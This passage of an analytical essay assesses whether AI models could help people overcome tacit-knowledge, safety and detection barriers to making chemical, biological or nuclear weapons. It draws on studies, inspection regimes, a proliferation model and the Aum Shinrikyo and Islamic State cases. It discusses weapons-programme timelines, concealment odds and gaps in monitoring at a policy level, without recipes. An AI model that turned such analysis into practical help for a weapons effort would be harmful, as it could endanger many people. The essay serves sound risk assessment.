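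It is difficult to say how much of that time was due to missing skill, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Dennis describes a case without this problem, the second weapons laboratory that the United States opened in 1952. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, and their first two tests failed. But they had deliberately tried something very different from the older designs, so the failures may be due as much to ambition as to inexperience.

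The interviews are also relevant to AI because the designers already had powerful software. By the 1990s an American program for simulating nuclear explosions could be a million lines long. The designers insisted that such software did not remove the need for human judgement, and at most a few dozen people in the country fully had that judgement. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer. He adds that between 10% and 30% of all American nuclear tests checked whether the programs' predictions could be trusted. A newcomer with an AI model but no nuclear tests could not check predictions this way.

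These designers were refining advanced weapons, though, and a first weapon can be much cruder. MacKenzie and Spinardi say their research doesn't rule out someone building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts. In the 1960s, the US government's Nth Country Experiment had inexperienced physicists design a bomb from public sources, although only on paper. The designers' decades of experience are therefore weaker evidence about the chances of a maker who would accept a cruder weapon.

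Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a nuclear programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. That seems to fit the history better than the idea of an absolute barrier. If missing skill protects mainly by causing delay, an adviser who shortens the delay could remove some of that protection without making anything newly possible.

### Skill that belongs to a group

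Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that most discussion of AI defines tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a collection of laboratory tips. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that individuals hold only part of this knowledge. Some of their skill is so unconscious that they cannot know they are passing it on. A team also builds up communal knowledge, which no single member has in full and which tends to disappear when the team splits up. Other knowledge lies in an organisation's habits of dividing work and reasoning about problems.

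Her main example is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, whose task was to produce an anthrax weapon designed at an institute in Russia. The plant received extensive written procedures and samples but still needed five years to succeed. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the original scientists came to work with them. Adapting the process to the plant's own equipment, staff and surroundings took three additional years of testing, and the final product differed from the original.

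This is good evidence that documents were not enough. The plant had professional staff and the backing of a superpower, so lack of money or basic training cannot explain the delay. But the Soviet military wanted a reliable weapon in bulk, and part of the delay came from adapting a process to a new factory, which is a common problem in civilian industry too. A small group with lower standards would have less of this work to do, but also far fewer people to solve the remaining problems.

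Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview, adds more cases. Leading virologists at another Soviet institute needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with specialists from an older facility training them. American scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. She also describes a Belgian researcher who spent a year in a New York laboratory learning a single technique in ordinary biology. He mastered it there but could not make it work after he went home.

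She thinks secrecy slows learning even further. Governments and groups that hide a weapons programme keep its members apart so that none of them can reveal much, and the person who could solve a problem may never hear of it. They also appoint people for loyalty over competence. A dentist with no expertise in biology headed one facility in South Africa's biological weapons programme. An AI model could make up for some of this by answering general scientific questions for people who are forbidden to consult their colleagues, but it could not supply those colleagues' latest findings.

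#### From biology to chemistry and nuclear engineering

Ouagrham-Gormley's detailed cases are biological, and she says in the interview that living material makes a difference. Organisms vary, react to their surroundings and behave differently from one species to the next, so a team that switches organisms must relearn most of its skills. Chemical agents and nuclear materials are more stable. Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, that contamination is also worse in biology because a single stray bacterium can multiply until it takes over a culture.

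Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is therefore weaker for chemistry, though part of it still applies. The laser and sapphire studies show that written instructions leave things out in the physical sciences too, and her points about teamwork and secrecy are not specific to biology. But a chemist's training applies to a wide range of substances, and Bajema and Zarka point out how much civilian and military chemistry overlap. A professional chemist may already have much of the personal skill that a biologist would have to acquire for each organism. Ouagrham-Gormley's article has no chemical case comparable to Stepnogorsk that would show how long the rest takes.

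The evidence is more direct for nuclear engineering. She cites research from the 1990s, also based on interviews with American weapons scientists, which found that turning a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist takes five to ten years. She also says that Iraq and Libya bought uranium enrichment equipment that inspectors later found still in its crates, because nobody there knew how to use it. These failures suggest that skill is a real obstacle in nuclear work, even for states with money and time. They are weak evidence about small groups, few of which would get far enough for skill to matter.

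### What a model can put into words

Brent and McKelvey, writing for the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institution, make the strongest attack on this view. They want people to stop presuming that making biological weapons requires any tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, they divide the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could give guidance on each one. Under their definition, knowledge is no longer tacit once someone puts it into words.

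This definition assumes part of their conclusion. Whatever a model can explain counts as explicit, so the tacit part can only shrink. But it also means that sceptics who say a stage needs tacit knowledge should be able to name an ability the stage needs and explain why words can't convey it. Many of Collins's examples would fail that test, including the short wire.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is the Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive. He had no formal scientific training and relied on information from the internet. He had to choose between alternatives, work around practical constraints and find out why things had gone wrong, all of which sceptics say people learn only from experience. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the manual work of growing animal viruses.

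One success like this refutes the claim that an untrained person can never do such work from written sources. It is much weaker evidence about how often such attempts succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose the case for its success and there is no count of the people who tried and failed. He also succeeded without a language model. That supports their argument, because text and persistence were enough, but it doesn't show how much more a model would have helped him.

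Brent and McKelvey then held dialogues with three AI models from 2024, using a demanding virology task as a test case. They report that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance. Models have improved much since, so current ones presumably do better. However, the dialogues did not measure what a novice could do with that guidance, which only laboratory trials can show.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) includes an early attempt to sort skills by how well AI might convey them. It suggests that AI assistants may do little to convey bodily skill, such as the feel for handling a laboratory instrument. They are likely to help more, it suggests, with "weak" tacit knowledge, meaning tips that people could put into words but usually don't, and with "communal" knowledge, which combines many areas of expertise.

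Ouagrham-Gormley would disagree about communal knowledge, but she uses the term to mean what one particular team has learned by working together. A model trained on textbooks from a dozen disciplines can help a chemist with an engineering question, and to that extent it can stand in for colleagues from other fields, but it lacks the experience of working with them for years on the same project. Both sides may therefore be right, each about a different kind of knowledge.

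#### Reading between many papers

Ashutosh Jogalekar, a chemist and science writer, thinks that models can recover unwritten know-how by comparing more texts than any person could. Different authors leave out different things, so a model trained on all their texts can use one to fill the gaps in another.

The formula for alternative routes shows how much reading many papers could help. If each paper on a technique has a 10% chance of mentioning some important detail, the chance that at least one mentions it is 27% with three papers and 96% with thirty. According to Collins, by 1974 about thirteen articles citing the original laser paper were appearing every three months. Someone who read them all might well have come across a mention of the short wire.

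The calculation assumes that the authors' omissions are independent, but often they won't be. If nobody has noticed that a habit matters, or every author has a reason to keep quiet about it, reading more papers won't reveal it. Jogalekar's argument is therefore strongest for ordinary laboratory work, which has an enormous literature, and weaker for knowledge specific to weapons, which governments keep secret and few people have ever had.

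Models may learn from what experts do as well as from what they write. According to *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a model can learn from experts' decisions and put the tacit knowledge behind them into words that help novices. If this works widely, it would capture some of what Collins called unrecognised knowledge, which the experts themselves could not have explained. But the method needs a record of expert behaviour. A company can record its staff, while somebody planning a chemical weapon has no such experts to observe.

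Collins remains doubtful about how far models can go. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises recent work in which he and Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by drawing on an understanding that small, closed groups of experts form by talking to one another. They say language models currently have no access to this understanding. If they are right, a model could fail to spot that some published procedures are unreliable, even though specialists privately know it, and might then use a mistake from one paper to fill a gap in another.

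### Can a novice tell good advice from bad?

Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a novice cannot judge a model's advice, basing this partly on recent experiments that found critical errors in AI-generated procedures and troubleshooting tips. An expert is better able to spot these errors, but would still have to check the advice in the laboratory.

That finding applies to particular models at a particular time, and how much it matters depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose a task requires fifty pieces of advice, all of which have to be right. If each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all fifty are right is only 8%. At 99% the chance is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. A novice who couldn't recognise any errors would nearly always fail with a model that was right 95% of the time, but would nearly always receive sound advice from one that was right 99.9% of the time. People follow pharmacists'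 instructions every day without being able to check them, and they come to little harm because pharmacists are seldom wrong.

So the objection weakens as models improve, though probably more slowly than those figures imply, because a model's advice can only be as good as the information the user gives it. Olvera describes experienced biologists who notice that a solution looks slightly too cloudy, or that a bubble has spoiled a reading. A beginner who doesn't notice the bubble won't mention it, and even a very accurate model would then diagnose the wrong problem. This is Collins's mismatched salience, with the model in place of the expert. A model can reduce the problem by asking good questions, and Olvera says that AI systems can already give live feedback on video of laboratory work, though a camera can't capture a smell or the resistance of a tool in the hand.

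At any step, whether a user can try again after bad advice depends on the kind of error. They can recover from advice that wastes an afternoon, but perhaps not from advice that causes an injury or uses up something irreplaceable.

Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that advice adds only explicit knowledge. Even with perfect instructions, she argues, a user would lack the expertise to adapt them to local conditions. Better models don't answer this directly, but it is less clear than it once was how much skill a user would still lack after good coaching. If Jia and colleagues are right that judgement takes far longer to learn than basic technique, then a model that helps with troubleshooting has most to offer on the slower part. A beginner would still need some weeks of practice and somewhere to do it.

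### Machines in place of hands

If a person can't acquire a skill, a machine may be able to do the work instead. Collins lists this as one of the ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. Somebody develops a "turnkey" version, and users no longer need the skill its inventors had.

Scientific techniques that once depended on a few skilled people have often become routine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Today laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Similarly, in the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a particle accelerator often had to hire a student of the inventor, and now companies sell accelerators for use in industry. In both cases the know-how still exists, but most of it is in the equipment and in the firms that make it.

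Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people overrate how well machines and ready-made kits can replace hands-on skill. She says in the interview that even a PCR machine automates only one step, and people still have to deal with the problems it introduces. Ready-made laboratory kits have the same drawback. Scientists who use them regularly ask one another for help, and a solution that worked in one laboratory often fails in the next. An inexperienced user may be unable to tell whether a problem is the equipment's fault or their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi found the same with nuclear programmes, including Iraq's, which bought key equipment and then needed time to learn how to operate it.

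#### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and instruments send the results back to the software, which then chooses the next experiment. Unlike older automation, this setup takes over some of the judgement as well as the manual work.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California uses robots to mix and heat powders to make solid materials. In 2023 its scientists reported that it had made about forty new materials in 17 days. Other chemists reanalyzed the data and concluded that none of the materials was new, partly because the software had misidentified what the robots had made. The robots had done the manual work well enough, but the chemists disputed the interpretation of the results, for which the laboratory had relied on software instead of an experienced chemist.

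Pharmaceutical companies and well-funded research laboratories own most of the automated systems that Olvera describes. Specialists have calibrated each system for a particular series of tasks, and it needs recalibrating for any other, so a novice could not simply put it to another use. But Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from an AI industry body, describes biological work as increasingly automated. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise transferable in ways it isn't today.

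Specialists have judged automated chemical synthesis to be behind automated biology, probably because chemical work is more varied. Almost every step in biology involves liquid, as Olvera explains, and the most common task is to move a measured amount of it from one container to another. A robot that does this well is useful in thousands of different experiments. Chemical synthesis involves solids and gases as well as many kinds of liquid, and the way to separate and purify a product changes from one substance to the next, so engineers have fewer standard tasks to automate. This gives chemistry some protection against misuse for now, but many companies have good commercial reasons to work on the engineering problem.

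Computer-controlled machine tools have long replaced some of the skill needed for precise manufacturing, but a nuclear weapon also requires fissile material, and a laboratory robot provides neither that material nor the large plants that produce it.

#### Checks on who uses them

Some companies let customers use an automated laboratory over the internet. The customer sends instructions, and the company's robots and staff do the work. The customer needs less manual skill but depends on a business that can read the instructions and refuse them, a check that someone working alone doesn't face.

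Proposals for controlling these services make use of that dependence. Access checks would require a laboratory to establish each customer's identity, institution and purpose before accepting their work. Staged approvals would divide a project into steps and require a responsible person to approve each one, for instance before the laboratory carries out a plan written by software. This is useful because an AI system can produce plans much faster than people can review them, and the work would have to wait for that review.

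Olvera expects governments to regulate automated laboratories properly but notes that the rules are not yet in place. She thinks no legitimate laboratory would do the most dangerous parts of the work, so a customer who outsourced one part would still have to do the others. She is more concerned about how partial capabilities combine, which she considers harder for policymakers to follow than any single technology. A laboratory sees only the work its customers send, and an AI company sees only the conversations with its own model.

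## Danger to the makers and the risk of discovery

A group with the skill and materials to complete every stage may still not finish, because the work can injure or kill its members and other people may notice it. Both risks grow with the amount of work, so a long chain of steps gives some protection even against such a group.

### Danger to the makers

Few professional chemists come to serious harm over decades of handling dangerous substances, because they have training, proper facilities and colleagues who catch mistakes. People who work in secret usually lack some of these. Building a safe place to work takes more money, purchases and people, which gives outsiders more to notice. Working without one makes accidents more likely, and accidents also attract attention because injured people need treatment. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than a lone individual usually would, and it still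 had accidents and came under pressure from the police.

Danger also makes skill harder to acquire, because people learn by practising. Suppose each practice session carries a 2% chance of an injury that ends the effort. Someone who needs fifty sessions has a 36% chance of completing them without such an injury, while someone who needs only ten has an 82% chance. An adviser who reduces the number of sessions needed therefore makes the whole effort safer, even if each session is as dangerous as before.

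Advice can also raise or lower the danger of each session. If good advice halves the risk to 1%, the chance of getting through fifty sessions rises to 61%. If bad advice doubles it to 4%, the chance falls to 13%. A beginner who gets a confident but wrong answer from a model about a hazard may be worse off than one with no adviser, who might be frightened enough to stop. The protection that such mistakes provide against misuse weakens as models make fewer of them.

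The remaining protection is hard to measure because trials with harmless substitutes can't show how many volunteers would have hurt themselves working with the real materials.

The danger probably deters some people from starting. It won't deter someone willing to die, though an injury would still stop that person's work. States can protect their workers or accept the losses, so discovery is usually the more serious risk for them.

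### The arithmetic of staying hidden

If outsiders have the same chance d of discovering an effort in every month, the chance that it stays hidden for m months is:

(1 − d)ᵐ

| Monthly chance of discovery | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 78% | 62% | 48% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 29% | 16% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 2% |

Suppose a group has a 30% chance of making a working weapon if nobody interrupts it, and a 5% chance of being discovered each month. If the work takes 24 months, the group has a 29% chance of avoiding discovery, so its overall chance of success is about 9%. If an adviser cuts the time to 12 months, the chance of avoiding discovery rises to 54% and the overall chance to about 16%. The group is nearly twice as likely to succeed, although the adviser hasn't improved its odds at any step. An experiment that recorded only whether people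 completed a task would miss this effect.

Better detection can cancel out the secrecy gained by finishing sooner. A 12-month effort with a 10% monthly chance of discovery is about as likely to stay hidden as a 24-month effort with a 5% monthly chance.

The effect on the risk of discovery also depends on which months the adviser saves. Suppose a group spends a year on reading and planning, with a 1% chance of discovery each month, and then a year on practical work, with a 9% chance each month. Its chance of staying hidden throughout is 29%. Removing the year of reading and planning raises that only to 32%, while halving the practical work raises it to 50%. So an AI model that only shortens the reading and planning does little to weaken this protection. And if the risk comes from the number of purchases rather than the passing of time, working faster doesn't reduce it.

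The formula also assumes that all groups are equally easy to find. If half of them face a 1% monthly risk of discovery and the other half 9%, the average is still 5%, but 44% of the groups stay hidden for two years instead of 29%. Nearly nine in ten of the groups still hidden then come from the more careful half.

All these percentages are invented. Investigators can count the efforts they have found, but nobody can count the ones they missed.

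### Who might notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans its member states from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Members declare relevant chemicals and facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check the declarations. In July 2023, inspectors in the United States verified the destruction of the world's last declared stockpile (OPCW, 2024).

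Undeclared weapons are much harder to deal with. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of the country's declared stockpile. But *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (AFP, 2026) reports that an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets, only in May 2026, after Assad's fall and with the new government's help.

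The arithmetic assumes that discovery ends the effort, but in Syria the attacks continued even though other governments knew about them. Inspectors have no power to arrest a government, so the assumption fits better for a small group, whose members police can arrest once they find them.

Budget cuts can also make discovery less likely, even if the technology stays the same. Koblentz reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports restoring the number of industry inspections to 241.

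Governments require export licences for goods that have civilian uses but could also serve a weapons programme. The Australia Group is the main forum for coordinating these controls on chemical and biological goods. Its 42 member states and the European Union agree on common lists and guidelines (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2025). UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also requires every state to pass and enforce laws against the spread of these weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups.

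Much of the risk of discovery depends on the companies that sell the goods. A supplier knows what an ordinary order looks like, and can refuse one that makes no sense or report it to the authorities.

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls also hurt the programmes they fail to stop. A covert programme that can't buy the supplies it planned to use has to find substitutes, which may not suit one another or the process. Its staff then lose time making everything work together, as happened for years at Stepnogorsk. If the chance of discovery is 5% a month, one extra year cuts the chance of staying hidden almost in half. If Amodei is right that AI works like technical support, AI could help a programme recover some of that time.

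The main nuclear weapons inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons let them into civilian nuclear sites, where they check records and use seals and cameras to find out whether any material is missing. They concentrate on fissile material because the plants that produce it are large or give off detectable emissions. The inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme, which was revealed in 1991, because they looked mainly at declared sites. The IAEA then gained wider powers, though only in states that agree to them. Governments often share information from spy satellites and other intelligence with the agency.

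Neither organisation monitors individuals. A small group declares nothing, so international inspectors have no reason to visit it. Its discovery depends on suppliers, neighbours, relatives, doctors, police and intelligence services. Most of the AI debate concerns lone individuals, and the record of international inspections is therefore poor evidence of how likely they are to be discovered.

### What the OPCW has said about AI

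The OPCW and Morocco held a global conference on AI in October 2024, and a working group of the OPCW's scientific advisory board began a one-year study in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group's 15 members came from universities, industry and the board. The OPCW published the group's findings in March 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026).

The group's main worry about discovery is that automated and remote laboratories "could alter traditional indicators of chemical weapons-relevant activity". Authorities that watch purchases of chemicals and equipment might then see only part of the activity. More of the evidence would be in computer records, so the group wants laboratories and sellers of chemistry software to keep good logs and check their customers. It also wants the OPCW to stay in contact with these companies and hold workshops where governments can agree on warning signs of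 misuse.

The change could sometimes help investigators, because a remote laboratory can keep an exact record of what each customer ordered, which a private workshop doesn't. The group notes that this depends on how companies design and run these services. It doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to misuse such a laboratory, so its findings suggest which way the risk may move but not how far.

The group thinks AI could help the inspectors too. Software could extract data from the declarations that states submit and look for inconsistencies, with staff checking the results. It could also analyse satellite images before a visit and help identify chemicals from sensor readings. But in March 2026 these were mostly recommendations. The group also recommended hiring data scientists and software engineers, whom the organisation would need before it could do much of this.

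### AI on both sides

Similar tools are in development elsewhere. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) describes work at two US national laboratories on a model that looks for anomalies in data from nuclear fuel reprocessing plants and alerts inspectors if material may have gone missing. Companies already use machine learning to check customers against export control lists, and banks use it to detect illegal transfers. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) discusses AI for monitoring laboratory activity and for working out which goods need a licence. The IAEA uses machine learning to analyse public information and large data sets, but many of its projects are at an early stage, according to *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala).

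AI could also make discovery less likely by speeding up a programme or letting a smaller team do the same work. Bajema and Zarka add that it might make it possible to develop weapons in ways that existing monitoring doesn't cover. Pan and Cheng are particularly concerned about powerful models that anyone can download, because the developer can't see how people use them. They also note that the IAEA has no mandate to monitor AI models.

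Companies improve general-purpose models because customers pay for them, and a weapons programme can benefit from the same improvements. But hardly anyone pays companies to build tools for inspectors. Pan and Cheng propose taxing AI developers according to the risks their models create, with a reduction for developers that help to detect weapons programmes.

### A model of the race

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, David Allison of Yale University and Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute turn this contest into a mathematical model. It concerns states that might try to build nuclear weapons in secret, and it starts from the gap between two scores:

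RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

RAI stands for Relative Advantage Index. P(t) is a score, not a probability. It measures how much technology helps a state pursue the bomb undetected at time t, in years from 2025. D(t) measures how much technology helps others detect that pursuit. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detection begins 30 points ahead. P follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off below 120, because even excellent design software can't remove the limits set by physics and materials. D rises in sudden steps because governments tend to improve detection only after a crisis.

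A second formula turns the gap into the chance of detecting an attempt:

Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

However good concealment becomes, this never falls below 10%. The model then assumes that states make secret attempts at a rate λ of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years worldwide. Multiplying λ by the chance of escaping detection, and adding up the results over ten years, gives R(10), the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade. The chance of at least one is:

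1 − e^(−R(10))

If R(10) is 0.40, for example, the chance is 33%.

Allison and Herzog combine three speeds of AI progress with two levels of investment in detection. In "Limited AI", P doubles about every three years at first, and AI models level off at about the standard of a capable graduate student, a level real models have since passed. In "Disruptive AI", P doubles every 25 months, the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. In "Transformative AI", it doubles every seven months. Ordinary investment adds 5 points to D in year three and 4 in year seven. A "moonshot" adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and makes the chance of detection more sensitive to the gap.

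The table gives the results for these six scenarios. The last column comes from a second version of the model, in which more states try when concealment has a large lead, and the rate of attempts can rise to up to four times its usual level.

| AI progress | Investment in detection | Year in which concealment takes the lead | Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years | Same, if a lead tempts more states |
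|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Ordinary | 6.3 | 16% | 16% |
| Limited | Moonshot | Not within ten years | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive | Ordinary | 4.4 | 23% | 30% |
| Disruptive | Moonshot | 7.2 | 12% | 12% |
| Transformative | Ordinary | 1.1 | 33% | 76% |
| Transformative | Moonshot | 1.4 | 32% | 59% |

The third column, most of which follows from solving the model's equations, explains nearly everything else in the table. The share of attempts that inspectors catch drops sharply around the point where concealment overtakes detection, from about 90% when detection is five points ahead to about 20% when concealment is five points ahead. Almost all the risk therefore builds up after concealment takes the lead, at about 0.045 undetected attempts a year. In the Transformative scenario, the moonshot delays that moment by only four months, so it makes hardly any difference. That yearly rate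 of undetected attempts also limits the ten-year chance to 36%, even if concealment leads from the first day, unless more states are tempted to try.

Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should invest early and heavily in detection. They think detection won't be enough if AI advances very fast, and that governments would then also have to control the technology or give states less reason to want the bomb.

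#### How far to trust the numbers

Most of the model's inputs are assumptions. The two starting scores are based on a general judgement that detection is ahead today. Nobody has measured them, the ceiling of 120 or the size of each improvement in detection. Allison and Herzog say that the figures for tempted states, which raise the worst result from 33% to 76%, rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". They present the model as a way to structure thinking, not to predict.

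The rate of attempts has the best support. About ten states have the necessary knowledge but no weapons, and the rate of 0.05 a year assumes that each has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in a given year. Past cases give a similar rate. Allison and Herzog count four secret programmes uncovered between 1991 and 2024. Two of these began before 1991, and the other two give a rate of about 0.06 a year. The count leaves out undiscovered programmes.

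The model's rates of improvement come from measurements of AI progress. Some abilities of AI systems have doubled every seven months, and in the model, states get better at hiding nuclear programmes at the same pace. Hiding a large plant involves problems that better software may not solve, so this assumption probably exaggerates the danger in the fastest scenario.

Some of the article's claims also don't match its formulas. Allison and Herzog say they chose the 0.4 in the detection formula to match the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90% of significant diversions, but when detection is 30 points ahead, the formula makes discovery practically certain. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. By their formula, it would cut R(10) by about 6%, because the share of attempts that escape detection would fall only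 from 90% to 85%. This weakens their claim that raising the minimum is among the most effective things governments can do.

The model also leaves out the length of a programme. Whether inspectors catch an attempt depends on the gap at a single moment, so a two-year programme runs the same risk of detection as a ten-year one. If AI shortened secret programmes, the danger would rise, but the model would not reflect the increase. On the other hand, the model treats every undetected attempt as a success, with no chance of technical failure.

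## What past chemical weapons efforts show

Few groups outside governments have tried to make chemical weapons from start to finish. Researchers know the most about the cult Aum Shinrikyo, because several of its leaders described their work from prison. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) used interviews and letters to reconstruct how the cult tried to make these weapons. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the study.

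### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara founded the cult in 1984. It grew to tens of thousands of followers, who donated hundreds of millions of dollars. Its recruits included young scientists and at least twenty serving or former members of Japan's armed forces. Its leaders were willing to kill long before they had chemical weapons. In 1989, members murdered a lawyer who was helping people leave the cult, along with his wife and baby son (The Japan Times, 2020).

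The cult's early attempts at chemical attacks, from about 1990, achieved little. According to *Other Violent Incidents*, a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice, Asahara's followers worked from November 1993 to December 1994 on a plant to make sarin for indiscriminate killing, and nearly completed it. In June 1994 they released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 140. That December they used another nerve agent, VX, to murder a man Asahara thought was a spy. The attack on the Tokyo subway followed in March 1995.

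In Matsumoto, the cult wanted to kill the judges hearing a commercial dispute. According to Fox News' *Study*, a report on the launch of Danzig's research, the judges survived, and the eight people who died were in a nearby apartment building.

Published death tolls for the subway attack vary. The Council on Foreign Relations' background article *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12, and the Ministry of Justice gives 13. Lokmat Times reports that 13 people had died by the end of 1996 and that a woman left with severe brain damage by the attack died in March 2020. Her death brings the toll to 14, which Jiji Press also gives in *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*. *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, gives 19, which matches none of the other counts.

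Aum's chemical weapons killed 23 people, including the Matsumoto victims and the man murdered in December. The ministry also counts more than 5,800 people injured in the subway, based on who received benefit payments. Some of them still had after-effects 25 years later, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*.

#### What held the cult back

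*New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the ten observations in which Danzig's team summarised its findings. The cult had repeated accidents in both its chemical and biological programmes, but they didn't make it give up. It also struggled to deliver its weapons, and Danzig's team expects other groups to have the same trouble.

Other problems came from the way the cult worked. A small group of leaders did most of the important work, which helped to keep it secret but shut out people whose skills they could have used. Asahara's authority made it easy to start and fund programmes, but it also put people with poor judgement in charge. Some of them exaggerated their progress to please him, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). An AI model could have supplied some of the missing expertise without the leaders having to tell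 anyone else about the work. It seems less likely to have stopped people from exaggerating their progress, or Asahara from believing them.

The police could have stopped the cult much earlier. Wittes quotes a newspaper column saying the police had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons but couldn't prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. A lawyer for the survivors blames a botched investigation that failed to connect the cult with its earlier crimes, and told ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* that the attack "could have been prevented". Police raided the cult's headquarters two days after the attack.

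Danzig's team calls the police effort "remarkably lax" but finds that it still did a lot of good. Occasional police action, or just the expectation of it, made Aum shelve its programmes several times. A simple calculation of the odds of discovery misses these repeated delays because it treats discovery as a single event that ends the programme. Police pressure may also have done harm. The cult's leaders learned of planned raids before the subway attack, and this may have both pushed them to act and limited what they could prepare.

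The biological programme failed completely, while Danzig's team judges the chemical one to have been even more capable than the subway attack suggested. Danzig attributed the difference partly to skill, saying at the launch that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, but that with chemical weapons "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". This suggests that the argument about tacit knowledge can't be applied to chemistry unchanged, though Danzig was talking about trained people, not novices. The comparison between the two programmes is also imperfect, because the cult's leading biologist had trained in the wrong branch of biology.

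The study suggests, as a rule of thumb, that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum's chemical effort lasted about five years, including accidents and interruptions. Weeks can't describe a whole effort like that, so the order of the four is probably more reliable than the numbers.

#### Two lessons from one case

Sceptics can find support in this history. Despite its money and scientists, Aum killed fewer people in all its chemical attacks combined than some single conventional attacks have. The Oklahoma City bombing, a month after the subway attack, killed 168. If success means achieving what Asahara hoped for, the many steps did protect people.

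But it protected them only from the worst. An effort that failed by its own standards still killed 23 people and injured thousands.

Danzig compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which a group keeps firing empty chambers "and then one of the chambers turns out to be loaded". With one loaded chamber in six and a fresh spin before every try, the chance of at least one shot in six tries is 67%. A group that learns from its failures has better odds, so Danzig's team thinks that failures may be more of a warning than a comfort. But this applies only to groups that persist, and many presumably give up or get caught.

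### The Islamic State and Iraq

Unlike Aum, the Islamic State held territory where the police couldn't reach it, having seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack, 2017) traces the group's programme back to militants who became interested in chemical weapons in 1999. For about fifteen years these groups achieved little. American, Iraqi and Jordanian forces captured their laboratories and broke up their plots.

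That changed once the Islamic State controlled the city of Mosul. Within about a year, it was making mustard agent, which armies had used in the First World War, and firing it at Kurdish forces. Strack credits the group's secure territory and its access to laboratories and industrial chemicals. The Islamic State was the first non-state group to combine a banned agent it had made itself with a projectile. WaterISAC's *How the Islamic State Developed Chemical Weapons* (2019) cites an Iraqi scientist whom the group forced to work for it, whose account confirms that it developed these weapons itself instead of capturing them.

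The militants had some intent and some basic knowledge all along, so the long wait suggests that neither was the main obstacle. This isn't proof, because the group also gained people and money in 2014.

At least one team of specialists worked on the programme, and it seems to have included foreigners with relevant training, veterans of earlier militant groups and a few former employees of Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme. Strack thinks that people overstate the importance of these former employees, who were probably junior. He also points out that there is no public evidence that the Islamic State ever made a nerve agent, as Aum had done twenty years earlier. So a group that governed millions of people ended up with a less advanced weapon than a religious cult. The specialists a group recruits may matter as much as its size or wealth.

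Strack cites a data set with at least 76 chemical attacks over three years, many of them unverified. According to WaterISAC, the group's chemical weapons caused hundreds of casualties. Even if the total was nearly a thousand, the average would be about 13 casualties per attack, including the injured. Strack judges that the weapons were no deadlier than ordinary mortar and rocket fire and worked mainly by frightening people. The group later got a similar effect from small drones, which were cheaper and easier to use.

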